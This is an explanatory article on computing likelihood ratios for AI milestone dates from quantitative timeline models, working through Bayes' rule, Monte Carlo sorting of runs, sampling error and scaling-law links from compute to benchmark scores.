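# Deriving likelihood ratios for AI developments from quantitative timeline models

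## Likelihood ratios and quantitative timeline models

A quantitative timeline model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about spending, hardware and research progress into a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach some milestone. Forecasters mostly use these models to estimate that date, but they can also run the equations forward to estimate how probable a particular event, such as a benchmark score by a certain month, would be if the milestone came early and if it came late. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio, which determines how much the event should change anyone's belief that the milestone will come early.

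In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts he made in August 2025 for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. He had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster progress than most people expected. AI reached 94% by September 2026.

Suppose that before that score came in, a reader gave even odds that the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive before 2030. The AC is the milestone at which a developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI. To update her odds, she needs the probability of that score if the AC arrives before 2030 and its probability if the AC doesn't. The forecast of 32% is a single expectation, so it isn't enough to work out how far her odds should move, even though the score beat it by years.

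### Bayes' rule in odds form

Call "the AC arrives before 2030" the short hypothesis and "the AC arrives in 2030 or later, or never" the long hypothesis. Write $e$ for the observed event. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that Yudkowsky, So8res and Church, in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, set out, is then

$$\frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{short})}{P(e\mid\text{long})}=\frac{P(\text{short}\mid e)}{P(\text{long}\mid e)}$$

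Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that a score of 94% by September 2026 has a 30% chance if the AC comes before 2030 and a 10% chance if it comes later. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so observing that score would raise even odds of the AC coming before 2030 to 3:1, a probability of 3/(3+1), or 75%.

Someone who started at 10% (odds of 1:9) would end at 3:9, or 25%, and someone who started at 90% (9:1) would end at 27:1, or about 96%. All three people apply the same ratio, so they can argue about the evidence without first agreeing on a prior. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so 3% and 1% would have given the same answer as 30% and 10%.

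If the chances had been 30% and 28%, the ratio would be about 1.07 and the reader would move from 50% to just under 52%. This would be true however impressive the score was, because an event that is about equally likely in both kinds of future does little to distinguish them.

A report of 5 November 2026 on METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drew very different reactions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to imply that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive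 model distribution, made less than three months earlier, had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by then. All of them moved their forecasts for a fully automated AI researcher to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a commentator who, in contrast, found nothing surprising in the report and made only minor updates.

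A small change in belief can come from weak evidence or from a prior that was already close to certainty. The commentator's calm may reflect a likelihood ratio near 1, but he also wrote that he had made his major updates earlier, and a person already at 90% moves only to 96% on a ratio of 3.

The 4% figure is the chance of the event averaged over early and late worlds, not a likelihood ratio. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose distribution it was, had given the automated researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so 4% is roughly the plain average of the two likelihoods. They might have been 7% and 1%, which makes a ratio of 7 and takes even odds to about 88%. They might also both have been 4%, in which case the event was unlikely under the model but is no evidence about the date.

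### Short and long as composite hypotheses

Where do the two likelihoods come from? With a coin there is no mystery: a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives a definite probability to four heads in five tosses. "The AC arrives before 2030" gives no definite probability to any benchmark score. It is a composite hypothesis, which covers a great many possible worlds, and its likelihood is an average over them:

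$$P(e\mid\text{short})=\sum_{w}P(e\mid w)\,P(w\mid\text{short})$$

Here $w$ runs over the worlds in which the AC comes before 2030. Statisticians usually call this ratio a Bayes factor. *Bayes factors for accelerated life testing models* (2021) credits the method to Jeffreys and gives the rule that posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds.

An example from *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) shows how much the weights $P(w\mid\text{short})$ matter. A hypothesis allows two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 10% of the time (weight 0.4) and one that lands heads 80% of the time (weight 0.6). Four heads in five tosses have probability 0.00045 with the 10% coin and 0.41 with the 80% coin, so the weighted sum is about 0.246. The probability with a fair coin is 0.156, so the ratio is about 1.6 in favour of the mixed hypothesis. If the 10% coin instead has weight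 0.9, the sum falls to 0.041 and the ratio to 0.26, and the same four heads become evidence against the mixed hypothesis.

*Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) explains that a Bayes factor doesn't depend on the prior odds between the two hypotheses, but does depend on the prior on the parameters within each. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) adds that the factor can stay sensitive to these inner priors even when there is enough data to make the parameter estimates stable. A Bayes factor also measures only how well the hypotheses predicted the data relative to each other, so a ratio of 5 is possible even if both predicted it badly.

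"Short" and "long" timelines each cover many different worlds. In some short worlds, investment in data centres is heavy and effective progress is very fast. In others, spending is ordinary and the milestone needs less computing power than people feared. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists limits on chip production, investment and energy that could slow growth in the near future. If one of these limits takes effect in 2028, after several years of scores rising on schedule, that long world looks just like a short one until then. The more weight such worlds have within "long", the closer the likelihood ratio from an early observation is to 1.

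A timeline model supplies the weights. It starts with probabilities for the uncertain quantities, calculates an arrival date for each combination of their values, and sorts the combinations into short and long timelines. Unlike in the textbook setting, the prior odds and the inner weights come from the same assumptions. A reader can still apply the model's ratio to her own prior odds, but doing so means accepting the model's assumptions about what worlds with short and long timelines are like.

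She also has to keep the milestone fixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it affects society. On this account, a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. A similar distinction applies to transformative AI (TAI), which is AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. If factories and regulation are the slow part of the path to TAI, a mathematics score could be decent evidence about when the AC arrives but almost no evidence about when TAI does.

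### Guessed and computed ratios

Most people update on AI news without running a model, by checking the result against their sense of how things are going. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that they skip the step that involves nearly all the work, which is understanding each hypothesis well enough to say how likely an event would be under it. This requires being able to "inhabit" a world in which the hypothesis is simply true, in enough mechanical detail to make deductions inside it. Doing so is trivial for a biased coin or a sick patient but hard for somebody else's theory of AI development, perhaps harder than describing the theory so well that its own supporters would accept the description.

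Many readers took METR's 2025 study of the length of tasks AI can complete as confirmation that AGI would come within five years. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. These readings can be compatible, because the same trend line can favour "five years" over both "thirty years" and "two". A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so people who don't state which two they mean can disagree about the direction of an update simply because they are comparing different pairs.

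There is a little experimental evidence on estimating the likelihood ratio directly, but it comes from language models, not people. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used a language model to help update numerical forecasts by Bayes' rule. When asked directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the model gave inflated weights that often had the wrong sign. Asking it to score the evidence from 0 to 10 under each hypothesis separately worked better. Those scores were only stand-ins for probabilities, and human forecasters may not fail in the same way. Still, the better procedure is the one that makes the forecaster, human or machine, consider each hypothesis separately.

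Guessed ratios also lead to errors when they are combined. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent *within* each hypothesis. *Bayesian updating in real life* gives the example of a theory that made it unlikely that anyone could steer GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, by training on human feedback. Success at this is evidence against the theory, but later papers that steer such models by other techniques add very little, since the later results are likely under almost any theory that allows for the first. A person who goes by feel may remember ten separate updates in the same direction when the evidence justified only one.

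Multiplying separate ratios can also understate the evidence. In the coin example, a second batch of four heads in five brings the correct joint ratio to about 4.1, but squaring the ratio from one batch gives only 2.5. The difference arises because the first batch has already shifted nearly all the weight onto the 80% coin. A model handles both problems by computing the probability of all the observations together in each world.

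*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Improvements to the modelling moved its median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than new empirical evidence had moved the forecasters' views. A likelihood ratio computed from the model therefore still depends on a good deal of judgement, but that judgement is expressed in named parameters, which a critic can alter to see how the ratio changes.

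Many published updates are more than a hunch but less than a full model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and found that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. It then weighed that result against a probable slowdown in compute and a possible speed-up in the trend. This is a sensible way to revise a date, but the reader can't recover from it how probable GPT-5's performance was if AGI arrives early and if it arrives late.

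### The parts of a timeline model

Timeline models use different equations but share a basic structure. They start from the growth rates of three inputs: spending on AI training, hardware price-performance (how much computation a dollar buys) and algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation). Spending and price-performance together determine training compute, the total computation used to train a model. Multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year gives *effective compute*. If training compute grows tenfold and better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same result, effective compute grows twentyfold.

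The threshold is the level of effective compute, or in some models of measured capability, at which the milestone is supposed to be within reach. The arrival date is the date at which the trend crosses the threshold. With steady growth the arithmetic is short:

$$\text{years to arrival}=\frac{\log_{10}(\text{threshold})-\log_{10}(\text{effective compute today})}{\text{orders of magnitude gained per year}}$$

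An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Sarma and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 1.08 OOMs. A threshold 6 OOMs away would then take 5.6 years to reach, and one 9 OOMs away would take 8.3 years. If compute grows sixfold a year instead, the 6-OOM threshold would take 4.8 years.

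Those parts are enough to produce an arrival date. A likelihood ratio also needs a link function, the rule that turns effective compute into something observable, because news reports give scores rather than effective compute. Observation noise is the spread of actual results around the link function's prediction.

Todd's explanation of his slow forecasts shows why these parts should be kept separate. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. This was an error about growth, which bears directly on arrival dates. He also made an error about the link function, because he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a logarithmic curve is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If the surprise on FrontierMath came mostly from the shape of the curve, the reader with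 even odds on the AC should hardly change them, because effective compute may be just where she thought it was. She should change them a good deal more if the surprise came from faster growth.

There is also a dispute about whether scores track the milestone at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. It draws on little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR investigated, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. If the argument is right, a model could predict every benchmark score correctly and still set its threshold too low.

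### Three families of model

The biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, sets its threshold at the effective compute needed to train a system on a par with the human brain. Its original median forecast for TAI was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the forecast by decades.

Compute models with research feedback also have a threshold of this kind, but in them AI does a growing share of research tasks before the threshold is reached, which makes effective compute grow faster. The main examples are Tom Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, from the research organisation Epoch AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's model gave a date of 2040 for AGI with his original settings and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms.

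Task-horizon extrapolation starts from measured AI performance and does not rely on comparisons with the brain. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and a forecaster can extend this trend to whatever horizon the milestone seems to require. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model used such an extrapolation to set the effective compute needed for the AC, then added research feedback, so it is partly the same type of model as Davidson's.

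## How a timeline model is run forward to give a likelihood ratio

Forecasters don't know the right parameter values for any of these models, so they draw each value from a probability distribution and simulate the future that results. Each simulation is called a Monte Carlo run. Forecasters do thousands of runs and usually publish only the spread of arrival dates. But each run also gives a level of AI capability for every year before its arrival date. A likelihood ratio comes from comparing these levels between runs that arrive early and runs that arrive late.

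### The procedure

1. Fix the event and the two date ranges before looking at the result. This means naming the milestone, the date that separates the short hypothesis from the long one, and the measurement that will count as the event.
2. Draw a value for every uncertain parameter.
3. Simulate the run up to the event date, and record the effective compute (or whatever quantity the model tracks) on that date.
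4. Carry on with the same parameter values until the run reaches the milestone, and record the arrival date. A run that never gets there belongs to the long hypothesis.
5. Apply the link function and the observation noise to the quantity from step 3. This gives the probability of the event in this run.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, then sort the runs into short and long by arrival date.
7. Average the event's probability over the short runs and over the long runs, and divide the short average by the long average.

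*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes a model simple enough to follow partly by hand. It forecasts when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The model starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, the best measured value in March 2025. Each run draws a doubling time for the horizon from a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. It also draws the time horizon that an SC needs, for which Lifland's median was 10 working years, or 20,000 hours.

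Suppose the event is a measured 80% time horizon of at least 8 hours in March 2027, and "short" means that the SC arrives before 2033. A run that draws 4.5 months and 10 years has a horizon of about 10 hours in March 2027 and reaches 20,000 hours in spring 2031, so it is a short run. A run that draws 9 months and 10 years has a horizon of only 1.6 hours in March 2027 and reaches 20,000 hours in 2037. If measurements scatter around the true horizon by a factor of two (one standard deviation), the event has a probability of 63% in the run with fast doubling and 1% in the run with slow doubling. (These dates leave out the model's allowances for cost, for AI speeding up its own development, and for doublings that get shorter over time. With those included, Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2027.)

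In symbols, the averages in step 7 estimate the integral

$$P(e\mid H)=\int P(e\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid H)\,d\theta$$

Here $H$ is the short or the long hypothesis, $\theta$ is a complete set of parameter values, and $p(\theta\mid H)$ is the distribution of those sets among the runs that belong to $H$. The integral is the weighted sum over worlds from the discussion of composite hypotheses, adapted to continuous parameters. The simplest way to estimate such an integral is to draw parameters from the prior, compute the probability of the data under each draw, and average the results. *A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling* (2017) calls this the naive Monte Carlo estimator.

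Textbooks usually give each hypothesis its own prior and simulate from each separately. *On computational tools for Bayesian data analysis* (2010) describes this approach for hypotheses that are regions of parameter space. "The SC arrives before 2033" is also such a region, but its boundary is hard to write down because it contains every combination of parameter values that gives an early date. The forecaster can instead draw from the whole prior and sort the runs by whether the SC arrives before 2033. The parameter values from the runs where it does are a sample from $p(\theta\mid\text{short})$.

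The simulated scores from all the runs form the *prior predictive distribution*, which is the model's probability for each possible result before the actual result is known. Sorting the runs by arrival date splits them into two groups, and the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result within one group divided by its probability within the other.

The likelihood ratio can depend heavily on how a reader words the result. For example, simulated scores on a capability index might centre on 60 in short runs and 40 in long runs, with a standard deviation of 20 in both. A score of exactly 80 would then be 4.5 times as likely in a short run as in a long one, while a score of 80 or more would be 7 times as likely. If the published score was 80, the right ratio is 4.5, because "80 or more" also covers higher scores, which would have been stronger evidence for a short timeline but didn't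 occur. A ratio of 7 is right only for someone who knows only that the score was at least 80.

### A model with six cases

A model with two parameters and no random draws shows the whole calculation. The gap between today's effective compute and the threshold is 4, 8 or 12 OOMs, and effective compute grows by 0.5 or 1 OOM a year. All six combinations are equally likely. "Short" means arrival within 8 years. The event is the result of an imperfect test of growth, which returns "fast" with probability 0.8 if growth is 1 OOM a year and 0.2 if growth is 0.5 OOMs a year.

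| Gap (OOMs) | Growth (OOMs a year) | Years to arrival | Group | Probability of a "fast" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | short | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | short | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | short | 0.2 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | long | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 16 | long | 0.2 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 24 | long | 0.2 |

The average probability of a "fast" reading is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6 in the short group and (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4 in the long group, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Three of the six cases are short, so the prior odds are even. A "fast" reading raises the probability of a short timeline from 50% to 60%. A "slow" reading has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and lowers the probability to 40%.

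The update is small even though the test is right four times out of five, and a better test wouldn't increase it much. A test that was always right would read "fast" in two of the three short cases and one of the three long cases, for a likelihood ratio of 2 and a probability of 67%. The ratio is no higher because the gap might be 12 OOMs, which would take 12 years to close even with fast growth. Uncertainty about the gap limits the ratio in this way whenever the evidence is about growth alone.

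If the gap is known to be 8 OOMs, fast growth always means arrival in 8 years and slow growth always means 16, so the original, imperfect test gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The same reading would then move the reader from 50% to 80%. If the gap is known to be 4 or 12 OOMs, the test has no bearing on the question, because the timeline is short at both growth rates in the first case and long at both in the second. The value of a growth measurement therefore depends heavily on what the reader believes about the gap, even though the measurement contains no information about the gap.

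The ratio also depends on the dividing date. If "short" means arrival within 5 years, only one case is short, the ratio for a "fast" reading is 0.8/0.44, or about 1.8, and the probability of a short timeline rises from 17% to 27%. If "short" means within 12 years, four cases are short, the ratio is 0.65/0.2 = 3.25, and the probability rises from 67% to 87%. All these results are correct and consistent with each other, because they use different definitions of "short". But someone who saw the reading first and wanted it to sound important could choose the 12-year cut and report a ratio of 3.25 without saying anything false, which is why the date ranges are fixed in step 1.

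### Parameters that affect both the event and the arrival date

Growth is the only parameter in the six-case model that affects both the reading and the arrival date, so the reading changes the odds only through growth. The gap affects only the arrival date, and the test's error rate affects only the reading. In general, an event can change the odds between short and long only through parameters that affect both the event and the arrival date. Without any such parameters, the event has the same average probability in the short runs as in the long runs, and the ratio is exactly 1.

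For example, a leak of test questions into training data can raise a benchmark score by a lot without bringing the milestone any closer. A timeline model that includes leaks will give a high score a likelihood ratio nearer to 1 than a model that leaves them out, because leaks cause some of the high scores in runs where the milestone arrives late.

Parameters that affect only the arrival date can be just as important. In Lifland and Jurkovic's model, Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon an SC needs runs from one month to 1,200 years of working time. That range spans about 14 doublings, which at 4.5 months each shift the arrival date by more than five years. Measuring AI's time horizon in 2027 would not narrow this interval, because the horizon reached by then doesn't depend on the horizon an SC needs.

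Forecasters can get round this by drawing two parameters so that high values of one tend to come with high values of the other. An event that depends on the first is then also evidence about the second. The second method in *Timelines Forecast* adds up the time AI needs to overcome a series of obstacles, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic drew these times with a positive correlation because they thought the difficulties were probably related. If AI masters large codebases sooner than expected, the runs that fit this will also tend to have short times for the remaining obstacles. With independent draws, the news would shorten the timeline only by the months saved on codebases. The correlation acts as an extra parameter shared by all the obstacles, roughly how hard they are overall, and forecasters usually guess its strength.

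A parameter that the forecaster holds fixed can also distort the ratio. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, points out that every run in the time-horizon model started from exactly 15 minutes, even though METR's data had clear error bars. Suppose the true figure was 30 minutes and the doubling time was 4.5 months. The horizon in March 2027 would then be 20 hours instead of 10. A model with a fixed start can fit the extra doubling only through noise or faster growth. If growth accounts for all of it, the inferred doubling time is 3.8 months and the arrival date moves nearly a year earlier, although the higher starting point justifies moving it only 4.5 months. If the starting value could vary, a higher start could account for some of the extra doubling.

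### A published case of sorting runs by arrival date

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to *Timelines Forecast*, includes a small example of sorting runs by arrival date to see whether a fast takeoff tends to go with an early SC. Takeoff is the period between full automation of coding and superintelligence.

Its measure of takeoff speed is $b$. Once AI has fully automated AI research, its uplift (the factor by which it speeds up that research) keeps doubling, and $b$ is the time each doubling takes divided by the time the previous one took. The definition counts only improvements in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. If $b$ is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. The project's earlier model, built for the *AI 2027* scenario, had a $b$ of about 0.7 at its median settings. In the new model, with Lifland's parameter values,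 $b$ was below that in 17% of all runs and in 35% of the runs that reached an SC in 2027.

Dividing 35% by 17% gives 2.1, but this isn't yet a likelihood ratio, because the 17% includes the runs that reached an SC in 2027. Removing them requires knowing what share of all runs they were. If they were a tenth, for illustration, then about 15% of the other runs had a low $b$ and the ratio is 2.3. If they were a twentieth, the ratio is 2.2. The correction is small in both cases because few runs are removed, and it would be larger if they made up more of the total. The two published percentages imply that fewer than half of the runs reached an SC in 2027, because if half had, the share of the other runs with a low $b$ would have to be −1%, which is impossible.

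AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the difference between 35% and 17%. Some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after the SC, so they bring the SC forward and speed up the takeoff. The forecasters also specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. The ratio therefore comes partly from the model's structure and partly from the forecasters' judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wasn't sure that the overall pattern was right. He suggested that takeoff might be extremely fast if the SC comes late, because developers would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then. If he is right, the ratio could be close to 1 or below it.

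Readers can't use $b$ to update on the arrival of an SC, because it describes a period after the SC exists. But the sorting is the same as in steps 6 and 7, and replacing $b$ with a simulated benchmark score from before the milestone would give a usable ratio. The percentages would also need recalculating, because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median date for the AC from early 2032 to mid-2030, and earlier dates would presumably put more runs in the 2027 group.

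Shared parameters can be hard to identify from a large model's equations. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* noticed that a setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets also changed takeoff length, from 2.7 years to over 4. This was odd because the model uses the time horizon only to predict when the AC arrives. One of the developers delayed the AC to around the start of 2040, first with that setting and then with a slower present doubling time. Both times, superintelligence followed 4 years and 2 months later. He concluded that these settings probably affect takeoff mainly by changing when it starts, since computing power grows more slowly in later years. He added that they could also affect it through the efficiency of automated coding. Experiments like this, which change one setting and hold the arrival date constant, are a practical way to find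 out why an event and an arrival date move together.

### Sampling error when one group is small

The six-case model needs no random draws, but a model with dozens of continuous parameters does, so its averages are only estimates. By the law of large numbers, these estimates get closer to the true values as the number of runs grows. *Bayesian Computational Tools* (2013) cautions that the variance of such an average can still be too large to manage.

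With timeline models, the usual problem is that one group has few runs in it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 samples of the parameters in Davidson's model. Suppose a reader asks about a very early date, and only 100 of 10,000 runs (1%) are short. If the event happens in 7 of the short runs and in 99 of the 9,900 long runs, the estimated ratio is 7, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 15. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 7 short runs in which the event happens. Increasing the total to 40,000 runs would narrow the interval to roughly 5 to 10.

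A likelihood ratio can therefore need many more runs than a median date. Even for medians, Lifland warned in a May 2025 update to *Timelines Forecast* that 5,000 simulations aren't enough to determine the effect of a model change to within one or two months. Recording the event's probability for each run in step 5, instead of simulating one score and noting whether the event happened, reduces the error without requiring more runs. A run in which the event had a 40% chance then contributes 0.4 instead of 0 or 1.

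The error is worst when the event is very specific, such as an exact sequence of ten benchmark scores. Almost every run then gives the event a negligible probability, and, as *Bayes factors for accelerated life testing models* warns, a few large values can dominate the average. Suppose 3 of 1,000 short runs give the event a probability of 0.5 and the rest give it practically zero, so the average is 0.0015. Another 1,000 runs might easily include one such run or five, which would make the average 0.0005 or 0.0025, a fivefold difference due only to chance. The same problem arises when forecasters reweight runs after an event.

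A simple check is to repeat the calculation with fresh draws and see how much the answer changes. *Importance sampling methods for Bayesian discrimination between embedded models* (2009) did this 100 times on one dataset, with 20,000 simulations each time, to show the spread of the estimated Bayes factor. Importance sampling can reduce this spread by drawing more often from the parameter values that matter and giving those runs less weight to compensate. A forecaster who draws very fast growth five times as often as her distribution implies would count each of those runs as one fifth of a run.

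More runs, or better-chosen ones, only bring the estimate closer to what the model's assumptions imply. The ratio of 1.5 in the six-case model has no sampling error, but it still depends on the assumption that the three gaps are equally likely. If the 8-OOM gap has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each, the same "fast" reading gives a ratio of about 1.9.

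## Predicting benchmark scores from training compute

In the six-case model, the evidence about growth came from a test with a known error rate. Real evidence about growth is usually a benchmark score, and compute-based timeline models have no equation for scores. The biological anchors model, for example, does not determine whether 2 more OOMs of compute would raise a mathematics score from 20% to 40% or to 95%. A forecaster who wants a likelihood ratio has to take the link function from research on scaling laws, which are fitted equations relating an AI system's performance to the resources used to train it.

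### From compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write one common form of the scaling law for loss as

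$$L(C)=\frac{c}{C^{\gamma}}+h$$

Here $C$ is training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For the standard architecture, $C$ is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. $h$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Researchers estimate all three constants by training several models of different sizes. If $\gamma$ were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the part of the loss above $h$ by 11%.

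Better algorithms lower the loss at a given $C$, so a timeline model would replace $C$ with effective compute, though the result would still be a loss rather than a benchmark score.

### From loss to a score

A score can't go below 0% or above 100%. A system that is far too weak for a benchmark gets almost nothing right, a system that is far too strong gets almost everything right, and the score climbs in between. The usual choice for this S-shaped curve is the logistic function, or sigmoid. It becomes a straight line if the score $s$ is converted to log-odds:

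$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\alpha+\beta\log_{10}C$$

Scores of 20%, 50% and 80% have log-odds of −1.39, 0 and +1.39, respectively. The slope $\beta$ is the rise in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute.

Ruan and colleagues credit earlier work with observing this shape, including Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), which fitted curves to publicly available models from different developers. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that compute predicted aggregate performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

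*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how the correlation between model scores and compute weakens at each step of scoring multiple-choice questions. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed answers summed to one reduced that share to 40%, and marking the top answer right or wrong lowered it further.

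Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct option a probability of 40% and there are three others. The model picks the correct option if the remaining 60% is spread evenly, but picks a wrong one if that option has the whole 60%. A curve for the correct option's probability alone can't distinguish these cases, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the resulting errors don't cancel out when averaged over many questions.

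One response is to leave out the loss and fit scores to compute directly, which means only one fitted curve can be wrong instead of two. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), however, found no predictable law in most cases, even with the same training and validation data. Some scores jumped suddenly, some changed direction as models grew, and some had no trend. Its evidence comes from models trained by two earlier projects, so it may share their biases. Still, together with Owen's result, it is a good reason to use an average over many tasks where one is available, and to allow for a lot of noise where one isn't.

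### From a curve to a probability

Suppose a benchmark score is 20% today and its log-odds rise by 1.5 for each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. The log-odds start at −1.39. If effective compute grows by 1 OOM over the next year, they reach 0.11, which is a score of about 53%. If it grows by half an OOM, they reach −0.64, or about 35%.

Actual scores will differ from these predictions because the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are uncertain and because individual systems lie above or below even the best curve. Suppose that the two effects together give a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds. A score of at least 50% means log-odds of at least 0, so

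$$P(\text{at least 50\%}\mid\text{fast})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.11}{0.8}\right)\approx0.56,\qquad P(\text{at least 50\%}\mid\text{slow})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.64}{0.8}\right)\approx0.21$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The event is about 2.6 times as likely with fast growth as with slow growth. (With noise of 0.5 the figure would be 5.8.)

This likelihood ratio compares two growth rates, and the ratio for arrival dates is smaller. In the six-case model, growth was fast in two of the three cases with early arrival and in one of the three with late arrival. Averaging over those cases, the probability of a score of at least 50% is 0.44 if arrival is early and 0.33 if it is late. The likelihood ratio is about 1.35, which moves even odds to 57%.

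The same event also becomes weaker evidence as time passes:

| Years from now | Score with fast growth | Score with slow growth | Chance of at least 50%, fast | Chance of at least 50%, slow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 35% | 0.56 | 0.21 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 83% | 53% | 0.98 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 96% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.2 |

By the third year nearly every run passes 50%, so passing it provides little evidence about whether growth is fast or slow. A forecaster could use a higher threshold instead. A score of at least 80% after two years has a probability of 0.61 with fast growth and 0.06 with slow growth, a ratio of about 11, because the two predictions have had twice as long to diverge.

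That figure of 11 is too optimistic, because it keeps the noise at 0.8 and treats the slope as known. An error in the slope affects the predicted score more as the prediction moves further from today's score. It also has the same effect on the score as an error in the growth rate. For example, a slope of 3 with half an OOM of growth gives the same 53% after one year as a slope of 1.5 with a full OOM. A forecaster should therefore draw a new slope in each Monte Carlo run, so that some of the high scores come from steep curves in runs where effective compute grows slowly.

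### How large the errors have been

Published tests give some idea of whether noise of 0.8 is reasonable. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent test using Delphi, a series of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The largest model, trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, solved 25.9% of the problems. A standard curve fitted to models with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP, only one OOM less, underestimated this score by 12 percentage points, an error of about 0.8 in log-odds.

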